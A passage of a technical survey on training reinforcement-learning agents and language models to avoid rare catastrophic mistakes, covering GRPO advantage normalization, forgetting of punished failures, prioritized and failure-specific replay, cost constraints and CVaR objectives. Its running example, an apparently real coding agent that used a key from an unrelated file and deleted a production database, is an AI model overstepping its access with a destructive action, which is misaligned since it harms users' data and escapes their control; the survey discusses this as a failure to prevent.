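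An alternative called Pop-Art, from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), adaptively rescales the quantities the network learns to predict. Agents using it learned from unclipped rewards with about the same overall performance. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to punish an agent playing Space Invaders, but clipping prevented them from setting a penalty larger than the agent's possible gains. They mention Pop-Art as a possible solution but caution that learning algorithms may still handle extreme outliers badly.

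### How GRPO cancels the size of a penalty

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the model produces a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Training then computes a normalized score, called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

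Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for a second network to estimate how good an average answer would be.

The division cancels the size of a penalty. Suppose seven of eight attempts tie and the eighth deletes the database, which puts its reward d below the others. The mean is then d/8 below the seven, so the failure lies 7d/8 below the mean and each of the others d/8 above it. The standard deviation is

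√[(7·(d/8)² + (7d/8)²)/8] = √7·d/8,

and the advantage of the failure is −(7d/8)/(√7·d/8) = −√7, or about −2.65. Because d has dropped out, the result is the same whether the deletion scored −1 or −1,000,000. It is also the same for a misspelled variable name, if that is the only fault in its group.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives a formula for any number of right and wrong answers, and it produces the same −√7 for this case. Implementations that use the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8 under the root, get −2.47. A lone failure gets the lowest possible score, −√(G−1) for a group of size G, which is −3.32 in a group of 12 and −7.9 in a group of 64, the size used for DeepSeekMath. Each failure in an evenly split group scores only −1, so GRPO does give extra weight to failures that are rare within their group,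 but it gives no extra weight to failures that are more harmful.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed the cancellation in language-model agents doing household tasks in a text simulator. The agents received a reward for finishing a task and a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus was often the main remaining difference between attempts, and the division scaled it up to full size. Wang varied the bonus tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, but the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, with no trend. In all three runs, the final agents completed at most 1 percent of their tasks. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of training without the bonus. These runs tested a small bonus rather than a large penalty, but the same algebra that magnifies the bonus also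 shrinks a large penalty.

### Variants without the division

A simple repair is to subtract the group's mean and leave out the division. With seven attempts at 0 and one failure, the failure's advantage becomes:

| Reward for the one failure | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.65 | −0.875 |
| −100 | −2.65 | −87.5 |
| −1,000,000 | −2.65 | −875,000 |

The repair strengthens the lesson from a failure only if the penalty is more than about 3, and weakens it if the penalty is 1. If a disaster carries a penalty of a million, one attempt moves the weights a million times as strongly as a routine error would, which brings back the variance that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned about.

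Developers who stop dividing by the spread of rewards have mostly done so for reasons other than severity. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO because it gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, although that bias helps with rare failures. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) leaves the division out when training agents that control robots, and *AlphaBet* (2026) does the same for agents that forecast events. AlphaBet omits it because, if the spread of rewards differs between possible outcomes, the division makes the model's best strategy a forecast that differs from the true probability, which also matters for rare disasters.

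Evidence is mixed on whether removing the division by the spread of rewards improves training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that the division makes rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 indistinguishable from rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and reports faster improvement without it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it helped when rewards were noisy and finely graded, but had little effect when they were sparse and reliable. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with a billion weights solved slightly more arithmetic problems without the division, but the difference was no larger than between two runs of the same method. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, arguing that the spread of rewards indicates how sharply the training objective curves,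 so dividing by it adapts the step size to each question.

In another experiment, reported in *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to call software tools. It received one reward, from −3 to 3, for correct calls and another, 0 or 1, for using the required format. With ordinary GRPO, the model used the right format 76 percent of the time. Without the division, the figure was 0 percent, although the model learned to make correct calls about as well. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. The difference in scale may have contributed, because the division had magnified the smaller reward when it was the only one that varied. If so, a penalty of a million could do much more damage to other skills.

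Their own method normalizes each reward separately and applies the developer's weights afterwards, so normalization would not cancel a weight of 10 on a safety reward. In their tests, though, weights were an unreliable way to set priorities. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems in short answers, then cut the weight on shortness to three quarters and to half. The share of overlong answers on competition problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Rewarding shortness only when the answer was correct worked better. A developer could similarly reward a coding agent for a finished task only if it had destroyed nothing. But this rule would not be enough for rare disasters, because in the database example an agent that loses only the reward for the disastrous episode still averages 0.99999.

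*ViRA* (2026) divides all the advantages in a batch by the same number, which preserves the ratio between a disaster and a routine error elsewhere in the batch. But if that number is the batch's standard deviation, a single reward of −1,000,000 would shrink all the other advantages to almost zero. None of these results comes from training with a penalty of that size. RoboHarness-RL, for example, caps its penalty for stalling at half the reward for success.

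### How a punished mistake comes back

Even if the penalty reaches the network at full size and the agent learns to avoid the disaster, it may return to the mistake later. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn it moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it goes past 1, it falls off the hill and the episode ends. A good player walks up until it is near the edge and then turns back.

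The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward for each available action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. It quickly found a nearly perfect policy, but with further training it alternated between that policy and one that always moved right, over the edge. In every run, the rate of falls settled at a constant level.

Lipton and colleagues attribute this to changes in the training data. The early falls teach the network that moving right near the edge is bad. The agent starts to turn back before falling, so its new experience contains hardly any falls. The old ones drop out of the replay buffer, or become a negligible share of it if the buffer keeps everything. The network continues to train on positions lower down, where moving right leads to higher rewards. The same weights produce its estimates for the edge, and without examples from there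 to correct them, those estimates drift. Eventually moving right looks better at the edge as well. The agent falls, the fall enters the training data, and the cycle starts again.

An agent that kept a separate table entry for every position would not have this problem, because changing one entry does not affect the others. In Adventure Seeker, the reward also rises all the way to the edge, so the drift tends to be toward the danger. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a robot barber that is rewarded more for a closer shave. A coding agent rewarded for finishing quickly may be in a similar position, since asking before a deletion takes time.

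They found the same pattern in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent earns 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but the deep Q-network typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, and its failure rate leveled off above zero.

In both games the failure only ended the episode, so a severe penalty might have had a more lasting effect. Saunders and colleagues tried this in the video game Pong, where they counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. At first, a person blocked such moves. After that, the agent could make them but received a penalty 46 points larger than the best score it could achieve, so no later gain could make up for it. The punished agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an unpunished one, which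 caused more than ten thousand, but its rate never reached zero. In the game Road Runner, where the penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best score, the punished agent sometimes got stuck in a policy that killed it quickly.

To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues studied a Pong agent whose dangerous moves a separate program blocked and penalized. They counted how often it attempted such moves with learning switched on and off. They also compared the usual policy, which picks actions at random according to their probabilities, with a deterministic one that always takes the most probable action. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in parentheses:

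| Policy | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice by probability | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

The deterministic agent made the most attempts of any agent while it was learning and none once learning stopped. If the attempts came only from random choice, it would have made none during learning either. This is better evidence for forgetting than the first row, where the difference is only a little over two standard errors. The network's probabilities also fit forgetting. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action continued to vary between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

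Those swings also make the zero in the table less reassuring, because the frozen agents may have stopped learning when the probability happened to be low. An agent would look perfectly safe if its learning stopped at a probability of 10⁻⁹, but not if it stopped at 0.3.

### From small game-playing agents to current models

These agents were tiny by current standards. Lipton and colleagues used networks with a single layer of 128 hidden units for Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole. All the agents started with no knowledge of their games and learned about the danger only from a few recent failures. A language model starts with general knowledge about databases, so it may remain cautious even if it forgets one punished deletion. We therefore cannot use the rates from Pong to predict how often a current model would repeat a mistake.

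The agents also learned continuously as they acted, while the weights of a deployed language model usually stay fixed between updates. The PocketOS agent could not have drifted from one session to the next as the Pong agent did. The fixed model is closer to the column with learning off. A small risk can remain even with fixed weights, because language models usually choose their words at random according to probabilities.

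Drift becomes possible again when developers resume training, and GRPO creates one of the conditions for it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that when every answer in a group receives the same reward, every answer has an advantage of zero. Once a model avoids the deletion in all eight attempts at a prompt and all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing more from that prompt, while other prompts keep changing the same weights. If the probability of the deletion then rises to one in 1,000 per attempt, more than 99 percent of groups of eight will still contain no deletion. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reasoning tasks, where the remaining failures receive large negative advantages but are so rare that the corrections are sparse and potentially unstable.

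The original GRPO includes a term that penalizes the model for moving too far from an earlier reference version. This should slow the drift toward the mistake if the reference version already avoids it. Dr. GRPO and RoboHarness-RL both leave the term out.

Repeating a severe mistake in a simulator does no harm in itself, and it gives the model another chance to learn if the dangerous prompt is still in the training set. The risk is that training stops when the mistake is likely, and developers release those weights. If the probability of a severe mistake rises and falls as it did in Pong, a test that last month's version passed is weak evidence that this month's version is safe.

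## Replaying rare failures more often

The agents in Adventure Seeker began falling again, despite the penalty, after falls had nearly vanished from their training data. One remedy is to keep the same penalty and train on the stored failures more often. The best-known method of this kind, prioritized experience replay, speeds up learning in many games, but it selects experiences by how badly the network predicted them rather than by how much harm they did. A separate store for failures suits rare disasters better. In a racing simulator, one such store more than halved the share of trained policies that left the track.

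### How prioritized replay works

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) developed the method at Google DeepMind and described it in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. The replay buffer holds transitions, each of which records a state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state. Ordinary replay gives every transition the same chance of selection. Prioritized replay works as follows:

1. The agent stores each new transition with the highest priority that any transition has had so far, so that training is likely to use it soon.
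2. Training draws transition i with probability P(i) = pᵢᵃ / Σ pₖᵃ, where pᵢ is its priority and the sum runs over the whole buffer. The exponent a sets how much priorities matter. At a = 0, every transition has the same chance.
3. For each transition it draws, training computes the temporal-difference error δ. This is the reward plus the discounted value that the network expects from the next state, minus the value that the network had expected from the action.
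4. Training adjusts the network in proportion to δ, multiplied by a correction weight wᵢ = (1/(N·P(i)))ᵇ, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. The weight makes the steps smaller for transitions that training draws often.
5. The size of the error, |δ|, plus a small constant, becomes the transition's new priority.

Suppose the network estimates the value of a deletion at 2, but the deletion destroys a production database, receives a reward of −8 and ends the episode. No further rewards follow, so δ = −8 − 2 = −10, and the transition gets a priority of 10.

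Schaul and colleagues tested the method on Atari games, with a buffer of the last million transitions. A deep Q-network using the method beat one using uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. The median score rose from 48 to 106 percent, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. That early version ranked transitions by error and left out the correction weight. When they added the method to a stronger baseline and included the correction, the median over 57 games rose from 111 to 128 percent, and agents learned about twice as fast.

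These results do not show whether agents stopped repeating severe mistakes. The main measure was the score of the best policy from training, so an agent that alternated between a good policy and a disastrous one could still score well.

### One disaster among 100,000 transitions

Suppose a buffer holds 100,000 transitions. One is a disaster with an error of 10, and the rest have errors of 0.1. With a = 0.6, a value that Schaul and colleagues used, the disaster's chance of selection exceeds that of a routine transition by a factor of

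10^0.6 / 0.1^0.6 = 100^0.6 ≈ 16.

The priorities, raised to the power a, sum to about 25,122, so P(i) for the disaster is 3.98/25,122, or 0.00016. With a batch size of 32, training draws the disaster about once every 197 batches, compared with once every 3,125 under uniform replay.

The disaster does not stay in the buffer forever. In the Atari tests, the agent trained on one batch for every four new transitions. At that rate, a full buffer of 100,000 replaces its entire contents in 25,000 batches. The table gives the expected number of draws in that time if the disaster's error stayed at a fixed level:

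| Error on the disaster | Draws relative to a routine transition | Batches per draw | Expected draws before it leaves the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 times | 197 | 127 |
| 1 | 4 times | 785 | 32 |
| 0.1 | Equal | 3,125 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 0.06 times | 49,500 | 0.5 |

The Atari agents would have started in the second row, because the training method clipped both rewards and errors to between −1 and 1. In the variant that ranks transitions, each transition's priority is 1 divided by its rank. With the published setting of a = 0.7, training would draw the top-ranked disaster about once in three batches, whether its error was 10 or 10,000. It would draw the disaster less often as soon as other transitions had larger errors.

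### Why the extra replay fades

Priority measures how far off the network's prediction was, so severity raises it only by making the first error larger. Once the network correctly predicts a value of −8 for the deletion, the error shrinks and the deletion's priority falls. A harmless event that the network predicted equally badly would have received the same priority. This suited Schaul and colleagues' purpose, which was to spend training time where the network still had the most to learn.

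Training recalculates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition. If later training makes deletion look attractive again, as happened with moving right at the edge in Adventure Seeker, the stored priority stays low. With a stored error of 0.001, the disaster has about a 60 percent chance of leaving the buffer without being drawn again. Schaul and colleagues mention a possible fix, a bonus that grows with the time since a transition was last replayed.

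*Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (Kompella, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that forgot what they had learned under prioritized replay. The agents crossed a grid with lava, locked doors and spikes that reduced their score. Training always started in the same corner, but some tests started a few squares away. Across 30 runs, agents with uniform or prioritized replay learned early on to complete the course from the new position, then lost that ability as training continued. Kompella and colleagues suspect that the networks fit the usual route, which avoided the spikes, too closely and lost their estimates for the squares around it.

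The correction weight also limits what extra replay can achieve. If gᵢ is the change that transition i would make to the network, the average update at b = 1 is

Σ P(i) · (1/(N·P(i))) · gᵢ = (1/N) · Σ gᵢ,

which is the average update under uniform replay. Training draws the disaster 16 times as often but gives it a sixteenth of the weight. Schaul and colleagues raised b gradually from 0.4 to 1 in the version that used a = 0.6. In the example, the disaster would start with about five times its ordinary influence and end with no extra influence at all. What remains is a smoother update, because many small steps replace one large one. That is useful when a big penalty would otherwise cause a violent jump in the weights.

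Leaving out the correction can make an agent too cautious. Suppose that 1,000 deletions look identical to the agent, but 999 are safe and one is a disaster. If training draws the disaster 16 times as often as each safe deletion, the network learns to estimate the risk at 1.6 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Kompella and colleagues note that this distortion doesn't arise when an action always has the same outcome.

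Finally, a first-in, first-out buffer eventually discards the disaster whatever its priority, and a larger buffer only delays this. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) used an alternative called reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of everything the agent has experienced. This preserves common skills well, but the smallest buffer in those tests stored only one experience in 200, so a single disaster would have had a 0.5 percent chance of still being in the buffer at the end.

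### Replaying the steps before the disaster

In their work on Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues tried preferentially sampling catastrophic states, but this did not improve on the ordinary deep Q-network. They give no figures and do not say how strongly they favored those states, so the result is a reason for caution but does not show that the approach fails in general.

Their explanation is that the agent needs a notion of a danger zone, the states from which a catastrophe is only a few moves away. In Cart-Pole, the pole can no longer be saved five moves before it falls, so replaying the fall itself mostly teaches the network about a moment when no action helps.

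Temporal-difference learning supports this explanation because each update carries information back one step. Replaying the last transition lowers the network's estimate for the state just before the fall, but the estimate for the state before that changes only when training also draws the transition out of that earlier state. Kompella and colleagues argue that oversampling isolated events is unlikely to help, because the earlier steps still depend on uniform sampling. Replaying only the PocketOS agent's deletion call would likewise do little to correct its earlier decision to use a key from an unrelated file.

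Another way to cover the earlier steps is to put the agent back into the situation and let it act again. Ferguson and Law (2018) tried this in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, with a simulated vehicle that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. Whenever an episode ended in a negative reward, they saved its starting state in a "catastrophe buffer". Later episodes started from one of these saved states with a fixed probability.

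The agent drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. It lost 1 point for a collision and earned 1 point for reaching the target, so fewer successful trips could have offset a drop in crashes. Ferguson and Law do not report the crash rate separately, so their result does not show whether the restarts prevented crashes.

### Stores that keep failures

Kompella and colleagues designed the buffer to replay the steps that lead to important events. A designer names an important event, and whenever it occurs, the agent copies it and the steps before it into a separate table. Every training batch takes a fixed share from each table. The tables are first-in, first-out, but only another event of the same kind can push an old one out, so the agent keeps the record of a disaster that never happens again.

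They tested whether this kept mistakes from returning in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing simulator. The agent drove alone and had to set fast laps without leaving the track. With uniform replay, it alternated between clean laps and cutting corners, the same cycle as in Adventure Seeker. The new version kept a table of the times the agent left the track, each with about seven seconds of driving. The table took up 1 percent of the buffer and supplied 1 percent of each batch.

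Kompella and colleagues then tested the policies every five epochs (training periods) in the second half of a 2,000-epoch run, with three laps per test:

| | Uniform replay | With a table of excursions |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that left the track, average over runs | 25.3% | 11.1% |
| Best and worst run | 21.0% and 30.5% | 4.0% and 18.0% |
| Average best lap, excluding disqualified policies | 114.46 s | 114.61 s |

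This is the most direct evidence that replay can reduce the recurrence of a known mistake. Even the worst run with the table did better than the best run without it, and the agent lost only about 0.15 seconds per lap. But one policy in nine still left the track, which would be far too many if the mistake were catastrophic. The agent also had plenty of examples, since at ten steps per second the table had room for roughly 1,400 excursions.

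A protected store that holds only one disaster can cause overfitting, meaning too close a fit to a few examples. If one place in every batch of 32 goes to a store that contains only the PocketOS deletion, training repeats that transition 25,000 times in the period covered by the earlier table. The network will probably remember that case, but the repetition adds no information about which other deletions are dangerous. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* suggests overfitting as a reason its smallest buffer performed slightly worse.

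Other researchers divide the buffer into safe and unsafe experiences. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) oversamples the unsafe part to counter forgetting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses two buffers to train a separate model that predicts danger. According to the paper, without a fixed share of unsafe examples, the data shift toward safe ones as the agent improves, and the model forgets failures it has already seen.

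How much of each training batch should come from failures is a matter of judgment. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) takes half of each batch from trips that ended in a collision. Early in training, when the simulated car acts mostly at random, this limits the influence of collisions, which could otherwise make the policy too conservative. Later, when collisions are rare, the same rule greatly overrepresents them. If the network cannot distinguish dangerous situations from similar safe ones, it will then overestimate the risk of both.

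### Other ways to set priorities

A large temporal-difference error can itself be misleading, because it depends on the network's guess about the next state. Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer (2026), in *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay*, therefore multiply each error by a reliability score. For step t of an episode, the score is

Rₜ = 1 − (sum of |δ| over all later steps) / (sum of |δ| over the whole episode).

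The last step always scores 1, because its error doesn't depend on a guess about the future. If an episode has errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 10, the first two steps score about 0.01 and 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on the disaster first, then moves to the steps before it once the network predicts the ending well. This order suits learning about earlier mistakes, but a step's priority still falls as its error shrinks.

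On ten Atari games, Pleiss and colleagues report a median peak score 22.97 percent higher than with ordinary prioritized replay. On three simpler tasks, agents reached the maximum score 16.6 to 32.6 percent sooner. These results measure reward and speed, not whether agents repeated particular failures.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents RARE, a method that addresses outdated priorities. RARE interrupts training at intervals and tests the current policy from a set of saved states. For each state, it estimates regret, the gap between the best result so far in similar states and the current result. States with high regret become more frequent starting points or receive a higher replay priority. If an agent learns to avoid a crash and later forgets, the regret rises again.

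In the main example, a car must reach a goal on a grid without hitting a wall. RARE succeeded with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for a deep Q-network and 0.65 for Go-Explore, a method that restarts from rarely visited states. Gros and colleagues measured success and average reward but did not follow individual crashes over time. Their tests during training on this task allowed an error of 5 percentage points in the estimated success rate, so a relapse that caused one crash in 1,000 attempts would go unnoticed. RARE also regularly cuts its archive to a few hundred states or fewer, and it may discard an old disaster that the network already predicts well.

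Replay priority can also depend directly on harm. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a simulated car with a risk cost that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the injuries, and replayed high-risk experiences more often. They report lower risk than with baseline methods, without a loss in driving performance. Harm-based priority suits catastrophic mistakes better than surprise-based priority because it need not fall as the network learns to predict the harm.

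The largest reduction in accidents comes from a project that did not replay failures at all. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, trained driving policies on more than 100,000 recorded traffic scenarios and compared six ways of drawing difficult moments more often. The policies then drove in 1,000 new scenarios:

| Sampling of individual moments | Collisions | Trips completed successfully |
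|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16.0% | 63.5% |
| Uniform, with added imitation of the recorded drivers | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| More weight on visible danger or complexity | 8.0% | 74.5% |
| More weight on rare actions by the recorded drivers | 6.5% | 79.5% |
| More weight where five simpler models disagreed | 5.5% | 81.0% |

The second row is probably the fairer baseline, because the weighted policies also used imitation. Success rose as collisions fell, so the policies did not become safer merely by driving more cautiously. However, the recordings show competent drivers, so extra weight on a near miss teaches the maneuver that avoided a collision. A company whose agent has deleted a database has only a record of the failure and would have to supply the correct response itself. The test also measured collisions in new situations, not whether a policy repeated an earlier collision.

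### Replay in language-model training

Recent methods for language models mostly replay successes. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes several that reuse high-quality attempts to save computation. *RLEP* (2025) mixes attempts from an already trained model into a new training run, and *ExGRPO* (2025) reuses attempts at problems the model solves only sometimes. Both methods aim to make learning faster or better, and a rare disaster would have little role in either.

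*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) adapts prioritized replay to GRPO by giving each whole problem a priority of p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The priority is highest, at 0.25, for problems that the model solves half the time. A task that ends in disaster once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise succeeds has a priority of about 0.001. In practice, a group of eight attempts would rarely include the disaster, so the priority would usually drop to zero and the method would move the task to a pool of solved problems.

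Fatemi retests solved problems to guard against forgetting, but the experiment retested only one every ten steps. Even when a problem is retested, eight new attempts would probably miss the disaster again. The experiment was a small proof of concept with 1,000 mathematics problems and measured accuracy on mathematics tests. Prioritized sampling almost always beat uniform sampling during the 250 training steps.

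Two other papers study forgetting directly. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) examines prompts that a model masters and later fails, and its method, ReMind, returns to them as training continues. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) adds stored successful attempts to GRPO and tracks the success rate on individual test prompts. In its examples, replay preserved earlier successes better or led to high success rates sooner. Tracking individual prompts comes closer to testing whether errors recur than an average score does, but the errors are wrong answers to mathematics, coding and similar problems.

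Replaying a failed attempt is harder because GRPO normally ignores a bad attempt once its probability under the current model falls below a set fraction, often 0.8, of its probability when the model produced it. Suppose a model issued a deletion command that had a probability of 1 percent, and training has since reduced this to 0.01 percent. The stored failure then has no direct effect until the probability rises back to 0.8 percent. Adding it to a group of seven safe attempts could still help indirectly, because the rewards would then differ and each safe attempt would get an advantage of about 0.38 instead of zero.

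*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) turns failed responses to instructions into positive examples. A related older method, hindsight experience replay, relabels a failed attempt with the goal it did achieve. This saves useful work from routine errors, but it would be a poor way to handle a disaster, because it would turn the PocketOS session into a positive example of deleting a production volume.

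*Self-ReSET* (2026) comes closest to replaying severe failures. During training, a separate safety model checks a language model's reasoning as it is written. If the reasoning fails two checks in a row, the method stores the unsafe opening in a replay buffer, and the language model later learns to recover from it. Because the current model writes the continuation, the outdated probabilities of an old attempt matter less. A developer could do the same for a coding agent by replaying a session up to the point where the agent finds the access token, then rewarding it for stopping to ask. But the buffer follows the current model's failures, so the developer would still need to make sure it keeps a disaster from months ago.

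## Limits on expected harm and objectives that target the worst outcomes

Replay makes an agent train on a disaster more often, but the agent still tries to maximize its average reward. Developers can instead change that goal by limiting the average harm or by training the agent to do well in its worst episodes. Both changes give rare disasters more importance in theory, but the agent has to estimate its average harm or its worst results from a batch of episodes, and few batches contain a disaster.

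### A limit on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem that records harm separately from reward. Each action earns a reward R and incurs a cost C, and the agent has to

maximize E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where d is the limit on expected cost. In the terminology of *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a policy that meets the limit is feasible. The developer no longer has to decide how many finished tasks would make up for one deleted database, only how much harm per episode is tolerable.

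A common way to enforce the limit is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works as an adjustable penalty. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the average of their costs gives an estimate Ĉ.
2. Training improves the policy on the combined reward R − λC.
3. Training updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a step size.

The multiplier rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. This works well for frequent harms but poorly for rare ones, because most batches don't contain them. Suppose a coding agent destroys a database in one episode out of 10,000, at a cost of 1,000, and does no other harm. Its expected cost is 0.1 per episode, which is twice the limit if the developer sets d at 0.05. But about 99 percent of batches of 100 episodes contain no deletion, so Ĉ is 0 and λ falls by 0.05η, as it would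 if the agent were harmless. A batch with one deletion has a Ĉ of 10 and raises λ by 9.95η, but the next 199 clean batches would cancel that increase.

Deletions occur about once in 100 batches, so λ rises over the long run, but only because the agent keeps deleting databases. Once the deletions stop, λ shrinks with every batch until the penalty may be too weak to prevent a relapse. If training settles with λ above zero, the average cost ends up at the limit, which here means the agent still deletes one database per 20,000 episodes and the constraint allows it.

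Setting d to 0 stops the multiplier λ from shrinking, because Ĉ cannot be negative. Every deletion then raises λ permanently. If all useful policies carry some risk of deletion, λ grows without bound, and avoiding deletions eventually outweighs all other goals.

An average can also hide harm when good behavior offsets bad. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to an earlier method that limits the expected harmfulness score of a language model's answers. If a very safe answer scores −1 and a harmful one scores 99, then 99 very safe answers and one harmful answer average 0.

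### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For an episode's return R, meaning its total reward, the definition is

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) · ∫₀^α q_x(R) dx,

where q_x(R), the x-quantile, is the return that a fraction x of episodes do not exceed. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. As α shrinks, it depends on ever rarer failures. Many papers use a simpler formula, the average return of episodes at or below the α-quantile, which gives the same answer if returns vary continuously.

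In the deletion example, deletions make up 0.0001/0.05, or 0.2 percent, of the worst 5 percent of episodes. They therefore add 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 to the average cost of that group:

| Episodes included | Average cost |
|---|---|
| All | 0.1 |
| Worst 5% | 2 |
| Worst 1% | 10 |
| Worst 0.01% | 1,000 |

The simpler formula would give 0.1 in the second row as well, because the other 9,999 episodes tie at zero cost and would all count as part of the worst 5 percent.

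CVaR reduces the penalty an agent needs. In the earlier example, where the agent deletes a database once in 100,000 episodes, the penalty had to exceed 100,000. For an agent that maximizes CVaR at 5 percent, 5,000 is enough. However, CVaR also gives more weight to routine errors in the tail. Suppose the penalty for the deletion is 10,000 and one episode in ten also contains a routine error with a cost of 1. The deletion then accounts for half of the average cost over all episodes and two thirds of the average over the worst 5 percent.

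The estimate is still very noisy, because CVaR gives more weight to disasters in the data but does not make them appear there more often. In 99 percent of batches of 100 episodes, none of the worst 5 percent, or five episodes, contains a deletion, so the estimated tail cost is 0. In nearly all of the other batches, one of the five does, and the estimate is 1,000/5 = 200, a hundred times the true value.

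### Blindness to success

The standard training method, the CVaR policy gradient, runs N episodes and changes the weights in the direction

(1/(αN)) · Σ (Rᵢ − q̂) · gᵢ, summed over the episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q̂,

where q̂ is the α-quantile of the batch and gᵢ is the direction that makes the actions in episode i more probable. Since Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive, the agent learns only by making the actions in its worst episodes less likely. With α at 5 percent, it ignores the other 95 percent of its experience, including every success.

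*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem blindness to success and demonstrates it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20 percent of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This path has the best average return, but a longer path around the zone has the best CVaR at 5 percent. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the longer path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5 percent, so it never learned to prefer that path.

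Ties make this worse. In most training steps, all of the worst episodes were ones in which the agent wandered without reaching either the guard or the target, so each returned −32. Then Rᵢ equals q̂ for every selected episode and the whole update is zero. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, and β is larger than α, the probability that training escapes within n steps is at most

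n · e^(−2N(β−α)²).

For a million steps with batches of 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, this bound is less than one in ten million. Larger batches reduce it further because they are less likely to have unusually few ties by chance.

A coding agent could get stuck in the same way if a quarter of its sessions timed out with the same low score. It would still learn from a session that ended in a deletion, which would score even lower, but not from one in which it checked what a volume contained, asked the user and finished the job.

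### Soft risk and staged danger

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first is a soft risk level, which starts at 1 so that the agent learns from all its episodes. It then falls steadily to the target α over the first 80 percent of training. The second is a sampler that learns which conditions lead to bad returns and creates them more often. In the maze, it makes the guard more likely to appear and the penalty larger. Importance weights correct for the uneven sampling, and a fifth of the episodes still come from the original conditions.

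The maze agent needed both parts. With the soft risk level alone, it learned the short path, because early training rewarded the best average. With the sampler alone, it remained blind to success. Results in all three test domains favored the combination:

| Test | Ordinary training | Standard CVaR training | CeSoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a guard | Takes the short path and sometimes pays heavily | Fails to learn the long path | Takes the long path |
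| Following an erratic driver | Has rare accidents | Stays too far back, with a worse CVaR than ordinary training | Has no accidents, and a CVaR cost 28% below the baselines |
| Assigning servers to user requests | Runs 4 by default and is slow at peaks | Runs 8 at all times | Runs 5 by default and adds more at peaks |

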